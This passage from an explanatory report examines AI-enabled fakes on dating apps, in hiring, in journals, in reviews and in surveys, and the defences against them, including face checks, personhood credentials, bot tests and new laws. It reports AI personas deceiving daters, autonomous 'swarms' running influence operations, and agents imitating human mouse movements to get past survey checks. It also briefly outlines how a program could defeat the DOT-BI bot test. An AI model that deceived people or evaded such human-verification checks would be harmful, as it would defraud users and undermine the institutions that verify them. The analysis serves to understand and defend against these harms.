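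Greig reports that the company gave the 70% figure to congressional investigators. The Hinge figure comes from MarketBeat's *Match Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Hinge may have had fewer bots to remove, but its figure counts interactions and Tinder's main figure counts views, so the two are not directly comparable.

Match Group's definition of "bad actors" includes spammers and automated profiles as well as scammers, and the investigators objected to this grouping. If 70 of every 100 views of bad actors were of spam accounts and 30 were of scammers, a check that removed 80% of the spam views and only 13% of the scammer views would still reduce the total by 60%. This is plausible because a face check is a much bigger obstacle for someone running hundreds of accounts than for a scammer who runs one and can show a face.

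The company's measure also depends on how well it identifies bad actors afterwards. If it used to identify 80% of them but now identifies only 60%, because those who pass the check are better disguised, a measured fall of 60% would be a true fall of 47%. If detection had improved instead, the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

Match Group made other changes at the same time. It introduced new detection models between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and this year it added 169 automated rules and improved 108 others, according to Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026). The best evidence that the face check itself matters, from the same report, is that exposure has fallen by roughly 60% in every market since the checks began there. The checks launched at different times, so if exposure fell just after each launch, a model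 that went live everywhere at once could not explain the pattern. Match Group could settle this by publishing monthly figures for each country, including those still waiting for the check.

Even a 60% cut would leave a large problem. Nearly 1.5 million bad actors matched with someone on Tinder or Hinge in the first nine months of 2025, and nearly 500,000 of them exchanged contact details. If both figures fell by 60%, about 600,000 would still match and 200,000 would still exchange contact details. A face check also limits only how many accounts a scammer can open, not how many people the app shows each one to. Greig reports that the median scammer on Tinder received over 700% more profile views in December 2025 than in May 2024, and investigators found that the company knew the app favoured such profiles.

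Match Group has said less about honest people who fail the check or refuse to take it. Match Group's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts the loss in test markets at a low-single-digit percentage of monthly users and revenue, shrinking over time. Some of the lost users were fake, but if a market lost 2% of its users and only 1% had been fake, at least half of those who left were genuine. The fall in revenue also suggests that genuine users left, since fake accounts seldom subscribe, though they do prompt some genuine users to subscribe. The company also reports that its net promoter score, which measures users' willingness to recommend the app, rose by about 10 points among men and 5 among women, but such a survey would miss people who left because of the check.

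Comparing each newcomer's face with everyone else's can wrongly match them to a stranger, possibly a banned scammer. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with 10 million stored faces would have a 1% chance of a false match. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The programs have improved since, but a dating company should still publish how often its check fails for different groups.

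### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A face check tells the app what its members look like. A personhood credential would let a site limit each person to one account without learning who anyone is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a group of more than 30 researchers from universities, AI companies and civil society, set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials*. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to trace what a holder does with it across different sites. One way to build such a system works like this:

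1. The holder visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are a real person without a credential. The issuer might inspect a passport or scan an eye.
2. The holder's phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a code computed from it. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. The issuer adds the code to a public list.
3. When the holder joins a website, the phone mixes the secret with the site's name to compute a pseudonym.
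4. The phone sends the site this pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The claim is that the pseudonym comes from a secret whose code is on the list. The site can't tell which code.
5. The site refuses the pseudonym if it already has an account under it.

The same secret and site always give the same pseudonym, so someone the site has banned can't simply return. A different site gets an unrelated pseudonym, so two sites can't combine their records on a person. This is essentially what Friedman and Resnick hoped an intermediary could provide. Replacing lost credentials is a weak point, because someone who reports a lost phone gets a new secret and therefore a clean record everywhere. The issuer has to limit replacements, which is hard on people who really do lose their phones.

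The largest deployment is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and checks that no earlier user has the same ones. Irises differ more than faces, so a search through millions of people produces fewer false matches. About 12 million people had verified themselves by spring 2025, when the company launched in the US and announced a trial with Tinder in Japan. DatingNews (2026) reports that Match Group's use of World ID in early 2026 reassured some users and made others wary. European Union law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These wallets mainly prove facts such as age, so a site would still need a way to spot second accounts. There is little public evidence so far on whether any of these systems reduces fraud.

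The most serious practical objection is that people can rent out or sell their credentials, and thieves can steal them. A rented credential still costs far more than a phone verification. Suppose a scammer rents one for $20 and contacts ten people before the app bans him. If AI does the talking at 3 cents a contact and each success brings in $500, the break-even formula for conversational fraud shows that he needs one success in about 250 contacts. With a 26-cent account, he needed one in 8,900. But the same privacy that protects honest holders prevents a ban on one app from affecting the others. If he uses the credential on 20 apps, it costs him $1 per app, and he needs only one success in about 3,800 contacts.

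Another objection is that the issuer can refuse people or create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that nobody depends on one. But if a site accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person can open five accounts, which may be acceptable on a dating app but not in a vote. In 2024 Spain's data protection regulator ordered the World project to stop collecting data, and in 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Critics repeatedly complained that the project offered cryptocurrency for iris scans, which made it doubtful that poorer people had consented freely.

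None of these checks would stop a real person who submits AI-written work, such as the ICLR reviewers who used chatbots. A credential holder could also let an AI agent use the credential, and the site would count the account as one distinct person even though software runs it full-time.

### Identity checks in scientific publishing

Publishers have moved more cautiously than dating apps. In 2025, following its 2024 report on identity, the publishers' trade association STM recommended that journals offer researchers a choice of checks. Researchers could log in through a university, use a work email address, or provide an ORCID record (a free online profile for researchers) to which an employer or funder has added information. A record filled in only by the researcher proves almost nothing, because anyone can open an ORCID account. People without any of these could show an official document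 or ask colleagues to vouch for them.

A rough example shows why offering a choice helps. Suppose a journal gets 1,000 submissions, 20 of them from invented authors, and 200 people use personal email addresses, including 15 of the invented authors. Refusing all personal addresses would stop those 15 but also 185 honest researchers, many of them presumably retired, between jobs or at institutions with unreliable email. Asking all 200 for a further check would stop most of the same invented authors and take about 13 checks for each one stopped.

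An identity check would have stopped Moon, whose invented referees could not have logged in through a university. It would have done little at Hindawi, where many of the corrupt guest editors were real academics. Its main benefit there would have come afterwards, because a publisher that knows who someone is can bar them from other journals.

### Meeting in person, and other tests of presence

Some employers have made entry harder by interviewing applicants in person. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that 30% of clients at Coda Search/Staffing, a Dallas recruiting firm, were asking for in-person interviews, up from 5% the year before. One firm's clients are weak evidence about employers in general. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said in 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person round. Perry's data show no rise in interview hours since mid-2023,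 so employers who have changed are probably moving interviews into the office rather than adding more.

In-person interviews are expensive if their only purpose is to catch impostors. The North Korean workers in the Wang case cost each company they deceived about $30,000 in legal fees and repairs. If flying in three finalists costs $1,500, the trips pay for themselves only when more than 5% of the people a company would otherwise hire are impostors, which is probably true for very few jobs. It would be cheaper to make new employees collect their laptops in person, since the fraud depended on an accomplice receiving the machine by post. The better reason to meet finalists is to see what they can do without AI, which is useful whether or not impostors are common. STOC's compulsory video serves a similar purpose.

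Online, the equivalent is a task that is easy for people and hard for software. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a short video. The number and its background are both made of random black and white dots, so a single frame shows only noise. But the two move differently, so people see the number at once when the video plays. In a survey of 182 managers, 181 read it correctly, taking 10.7 seconds on average, including the instructions. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed all ten attempts, and still failed after the researchers explained the trick.

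The test probably won't work for long. Both models are now a year old. A program can also solve the puzzle by sliding each frame until the background lines up with the previous one and keeping whatever doesn't match. Bleeker and Gotsch concede that a specialised algorithm might manage this, and someone has to write it only once. An operator could also have a person solve the test and let software do the rest. The test takes honest participants little time, but people with poor sight can't take it at all. Bleeker and Gotsch recommend a warning because flickering patterns might cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A replacement that newer models can't solve may well be harder for people too.

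### Raising the penalty for getting caught

Until recently, a seller who bought fake reviews risked little more than losing the reviews. Since October 2024, a US rule has let the FTC seek fines for each fake review that a business knowingly buys or sells, including AI-written ones. The maximum was about $53,000 per violation in 2025. Even a small risk of such a fine could make fake reviews unprofitable. In He and colleagues' example, a fake review costs the seller $19.37 and each extra sale earns $8. If the review brings five extra sales, the seller gains about $21, and a 1 in 2,500 chance of paying the maximum fine would cancel that gain.

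The calculation only works for sellers the FTC can reach. A seller abroad who can abandon one account and open another has little to fear from the FTC. The rule also largely exempts sites that only host other people's reviews. Enforcement began gently, with warning letters to ten companies in December 2025.

The UK took a different approach in April 2025, when its law began to ban fake reviews and also require sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. That year it also used older powers to obtain promises from Google and Amazon to act against businesses that use fake reviews. Putting the duty on the site seems the stronger design. Sites are easier to find than sellers, and Gandhi and colleagues' simulation suggests that a marketplace loses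 revenue when it removes fakes quietly, so it may not do enough unless the law requires it. Neither country has yet published a before-and-after comparison like Mayzlin and colleagues' that would show whether fake reviews have become less common.

The Romance Scam Prevention Act, which President Trump signed on 20 October 2026, requires dating services to notify users when someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud, according to Shiel's *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (2026). Scammers usually move the conversation to another app, so a victim may keep talking to one long after the dating service has deleted the profile. Until now, a banned scammer lost only his account, but the notices could also make him lose every victim he found through it.

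Detection errors will also matter more. Suppose 2% of accounts belong to scammers, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest users. Only 28% of the flagged accounts would belong to scammers. If the service sent notices automatically, most would wrongly identify an honest match as a fraudster. Human reviewers can prevent that, but Inland News Today reported that false alarms had already overwhelmed Tinder's moderators. A service could also avoid sending notices by recording its bans as spam, which is another reason for regulators to insist on separate counts of spam and scams.

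### Who ends up outside

How much a defence harms honest newcomers depends heavily on how common fakes are. The next table is based on 10,000 applicants and a hypothetical check that stops 60% of fakes and turns away 2% of genuine people.

| Share who are fake | Fakes stopped | Genuine people turned away | Genuine people turned away per fake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 0.6 |
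| 20% | 1,200 | 160 | 0.13 |

A check that makes sense for a dating app with many fakes can therefore do more harm than good at a small journal with few. If an institution adopts such a check as a precaution, most of the people it turns away will be genuine.

When an identity check refuses 2% of people, those refused are disproportionately people who have no documents or have good reasons not to show them. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Those with reasons to withhold their documents include someone hiding from a violent former partner, or a gay man using a dating app in a country where he could go to prison. A credential that hides the holder's name would help them only if they trusted the issuer, and for the gay man the issuer might be the government he fears.

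Refusals also add up across institutions. If five services each independently turned away 1% of genuine people, about 5% of people would be refused by at least one service, but almost nobody would be refused by all five. If all five relied on the same passport or face software, the same 1% would lose access to all of them. Institutions could reduce this by using different kinds of check, or by offering a slower route instead of a refusal, as *Clarkesworld* does with suspicious stories.

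## Forecasts: what has been predicted and how far older cases carry over

How much an institution should spend on defences depends partly on how many fakes it expects in a few years. The best-known forecasts are a poor guide to that number because they lack a method or a date, and earlier forecasts of the same kind have a mixed record. Past waves of fakes may be more useful, but only where they resemble what AI agents do now.

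### One in four candidate profiles by 2028

Gartner's press release *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) predicts in a single sentence that by 2028, one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake. It gives no method and doesn't define "fake", so it's unclear whether the figure includes real applicants who send a friend to the interview. Gartner's clients can read a longer report. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, also offers that report to anyone who fills in a form, but its page, *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification*, repeats the figure without explaining it.

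Gartner probably didn't base the forecast on its survey finding that 6% of candidates admitted interview fraud, though news stories often print the two together. *AI Deepfake Scammers Infiltrating The Hiring Processes At Alarming Rates, Gartner Reports* (Ascott, 2025) reported the forecast on 9 April, eight days after the start of the quarter in which Gartner ran the survey. According to The Decoder, Gartner expects deepfakes, voice synthesis and chatbots to make faking easier. That is a reason to expect more fakes, but not to expect 25% rather than 5% or 50%.

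The wording also changed, from "job candidates" in Ascott's story to "candidate profiles" in July. The fake share of candidates could be very different from the fake share of profiles. If 1% of applicants were fake and each sent 33 times as many applications as a genuine applicant, a quarter of the profiles would be fake.

A quarter of all profiles worldwide would be a very high share for fakes, because the total includes profiles for nursing and building jobs, which offer an impostor abroad very little. If remote jobs drew a fifth of the genuine profiles and nearly all the fakes, more than 60% of the profiles for remote jobs would be fake. Companies that process applications for many employers could check well before 2028 whether the share of fakes is rising toward these levels.

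### Warnings about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026, defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying their tone. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated messages on a schedule.

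The article gives no date or probability, and it calls the harms it describes "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. That makes it almost impossible to refute, but it names mechanisms that researchers can look for. For example, if AI posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking software may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, and people may suspect some genuine users of being bots. Both effects would hurt newcomers most, as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts for any place where new identities are easy to create.

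In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply accounts, local knowledge and judgement while AI supplies volume and translation. Their scale has four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate content.
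2. People direct a set of coordinated synthetic personas.
3. Agents adapt a campaign with less supervision.
4. Swarms revise their own intermediate goals.

The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic found, with more than 4,700 AI personas, seems to belong at the second level. Commercial fraud could well move up this scale faster than political propaganda. In one version of the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues note that such systems can't improve without measurable feedback. Fraudsters get that feedback at once because they can see whether a message brought in money, while propagandists can rarely tell whether a post changed a vote.

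### What became of three earlier predictions

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, he had three methods in mind. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage, or their computers might have to do a calculation that would take too much computing power for a mass mailer. He thought the third method, letting recipients charge strangers who sent them junk, would win.

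When Bill Gates predicted the death of spam, it made up about 60% of email, and a Microsoft spokesman was already softening the forecast to a "very manageable level", according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*. By the end of 2006, the blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) described spam as much worse. Microsoft later put spam at 97% of all email, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

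Whether Gates was wrong depends on what "solved" means, as Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* pointed out, because filters had greatly reduced the spam that people actually saw. One blogger, in *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008), reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days and missed none. (He also reported no false alarms, though he can hardly have read them all.)

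Gates was therefore roughly right about the result for people with good filters, though it came a few years later than he predicted, and he was wrong about the method. He expected sending to become more expensive, but it stayed almost free and filtering improved. His calculation test would also have had trouble with botnets. If each email needed ten seconds of computing, one infected machine could still send 8,640 a day, and 100,000 machines could send 864 million, all at their owners' expense.

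In an earlier forecast, from September 2012, Gartner predicted that companies would be paying for 10% to 15% of all social media reviews by 2014, according to infoDOCKET's *10-15 Percent of Social Media Reviews to Be Fake* (2012). The true share was still uncertain in 2014, according to the law firm Vorys' *Combating False Reviews* (2014), although New York's attorney general had caught 19 companies and fined them a combined $350,000. Later counts come near Gartner's range but don't confirm it. Tripadvisor caught just under 9% of reviews as fake in 2024, but that figure covers one site ten years later and includes reviews that no company paid for.

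Gartner's 2012 forecast was more clearly defined than its forecast for 2028, since it specified reviews that companies had paid for, but it still could not be checked. The forecast for 2028 will probably be impossible to check too, unless someone measures the share of fake profiles.

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a jump in poor answers on MTurk, many from the same few locations, and suspected bots. The recruitment company TurkPrime, now CloudResearch, traced about 60 of the locations to server farms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*. It then surveyed 140 people from those locations and 100 others. Both groups passed the tests meant to catch bots, but the server-farm group did worse on tests of English and cultural knowledge. The company concluded that the server-farm respondents were people with limited English.

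Later work supports this. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) ran four studies over five years and traced most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. When the team showed suspect respondents a picture of an eggplant, 96% chose the Indian English name, "brinjal", according to the Association for Psychological Science. The team also invited suspects to video interviews, and people turned up. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells protection against such fraud, but at the time, talking to someone on video was strong evidence that they were human.

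The people who raised the alarm were right that the data were bad but wrong about the cause. The tests that settled the question have since become much less useful because, as CloudResearch acknowledges, AI now lets click-farm workers with limited English write fluent answers. Chatbots can also supply American terms such as "eggplant".

Three cases can't give an error rate for forecasts, partly because people remember the ones that make good stories. None of the three failed only because it misjudged the technology. Gates misjudged which defence would work, Gartner forecast a number that nobody was measuring, and the researchers in 2018 blamed software for what people were doing.

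### Four questions about the older cases

Email spam, social bots and bought reviews are the usual precedents for AI fakes. Their lessons may not apply if AI agents change the conditions under which people learned them.

| | Email spam | Social bots | Bought Amazon reviews | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was one more fake almost free? | Yes | Yes for a post, less so for an account | No, about $19 in He and colleagues' example | Nearly, for a short chat, but accounts still cost money |
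| Did detection rely on crude or repeated content? | At first | Largely | Probably little, since different buyers wrote each review | Such clues are mostly gone |
| Did human labour limit the scale? | No | For conversation, but not for reposting | Yes, each review needed a buyer | Much less, though people still supply accounts and collect money |
| Did one gatekeeper see all the traffic? | No, but a few providers saw much of it | Yes, the platform | It saw reviews and purchases, but not recruiting or refunds | Depends on the institution |

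AI agents change little about email spam. Sending was already almost free, and spammers were randomising their text and images to get past filters by 2006. Email survived partly because providers also judged the sender, so an institution that can no longer rely on clues in the content can still cope if it has a similar way to judge who sent it.

Older social bot detectors looked for accounts that behaved alike, such as pages posting the same link within a short time. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), language models make those signals easy to avoid. *TeleTwin* also cites a simulation in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against AI-driven bots.

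The other change is that AI could reduce the labour needed to run fake accounts. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, ran fake Twitter accounts by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which AI could relax. That is plausible, but posting more doesn't create readers, and the small group who saw most of the content may have been the people already inclined to follow such accounts. The finding is weak evidence both that AI personas would have little effect and that labour held the 2016 operation back.

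AI changes little about bought reviews as long as the site requires a purchase. The lesson that carries over is that a gatekeeper may have little reason to act quickly even when it sees everything. Amazon saw every review and order, yet it usually acted only after a campaign had ended. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make a related point about social media, where fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

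### What carries over to each institution

Older cases carry over best to online reviews, but mainly on sites that require a purchase. The effort of writing a review used to protect other sites from fakes, but AI has removed that protection.

Peer review can borrow the method of examining relationships between accounts instead of the text they write. SAGE's peer review ring came to light because the same accounts kept approving one another's papers, and a large publisher can see that pattern however well the reviews are written. None of the older cases helps with genuine reviewers who let a chatbot read the papers for them.

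Hiring has no gatekeeper like the one that kept email usable. Someone who sends fake applications to 500 employers looks like one applicant to each of them. A software company that handled applications for a fifth of those employers would see about 100 from the same source, and vendors such as Ashby already hold enough data to try this kind of detection. But one wrong flag could shut a genuine applicant out of many jobs at once. Employers also want to hear from strangers, so they can't treat unknown applicants as strictly as email treats unknown senders.

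The precedents are least reassuring for dating, because AI removes much of the labour that limited romance scams. Dating apps can also screen conversations only until the two people move to another messaging service. The 2016 finding that mass posting had little effect hardly applies to romance scams, because daters want to meet strangers and a scam does its damage in one private conversation.

### Whether defenders or fakes gain more from AI

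The best argument for optimism is that defenders can check more than any single fake can imitate. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* repeats Rothschild and colleagues' point that an agent needs a credible account as well as good answers. CloudResearch, which runs a survey panel, requires a government ID matched to a selfie, and says agents would need stolen identities or compromised accounts to get in. Both are interested parties, but independent researchers found low rates of AI agents on the better panels, which is consistent with their claims. AI also lets defenders search for patterns across millions of account histories, more than any human team could read. Defenders can succeed by making most fakes unprofitable, even if some get through.

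The opposing argument is that every older filter relied on something fakes did badly. Spam repeated itself, bots posted in sync, click-farm workers wrote poor English, and romance scammers avoided video calls. Fakes that write well, talk and appear on camera remove all of these clues at about the same time. In a Gartner survey of 297 security leaders in spring 2026, 41% reported at least one deepfake incident on an audio call in the previous year and 36% reported one on a video call (Gibson, 2026, *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*). Like the hiring managers' reports of deepfake candidates, these figures show that the technique is in use but not how often it succeeds.

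The disagreement is largely about whether a fake that passes one of an institution's checks is likely to pass the others. Suppose an institution uses three checks, each of which misses 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine people. If the failures are unrelated, only about 6% of fakes pass all three, and about 6% of genuine people fail at least one. If every fake that passes the first check also passes the other two, 40% get through. Checks on text, voice and face look increasingly like the second case, because the same kind of software can defeat all of them. Adding a check on account history, payment or a postal address brings an institution closer to the first case.

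*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data but that no single method reliably solved the problem. The behavioural checks that panels rely on may not last either. Leib Litman, CloudResearch's co-founder, told the Association for Psychological Science that no AI agent yet moved a mouse or paused like a human, but Westwood's agent already simulates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Litman expects that AI could become a serious threat to surveys "within a short time".

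The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a marketplace, a survey panel or a large publisher, which keeps records over years. It is much weaker for a recruiter or a dater, who must judge a stranger from one or two encounters. Employers are responding mainly by adding encounters. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in a Greenhouse survey had added an extra human interview. Recruiters' judgement is not a dependable substitute for records. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted having turned away real candidates they took for AI. The share of candidates wrongly turned away could be far smaller, and the survey misses mistakes that recruiters never discovered.
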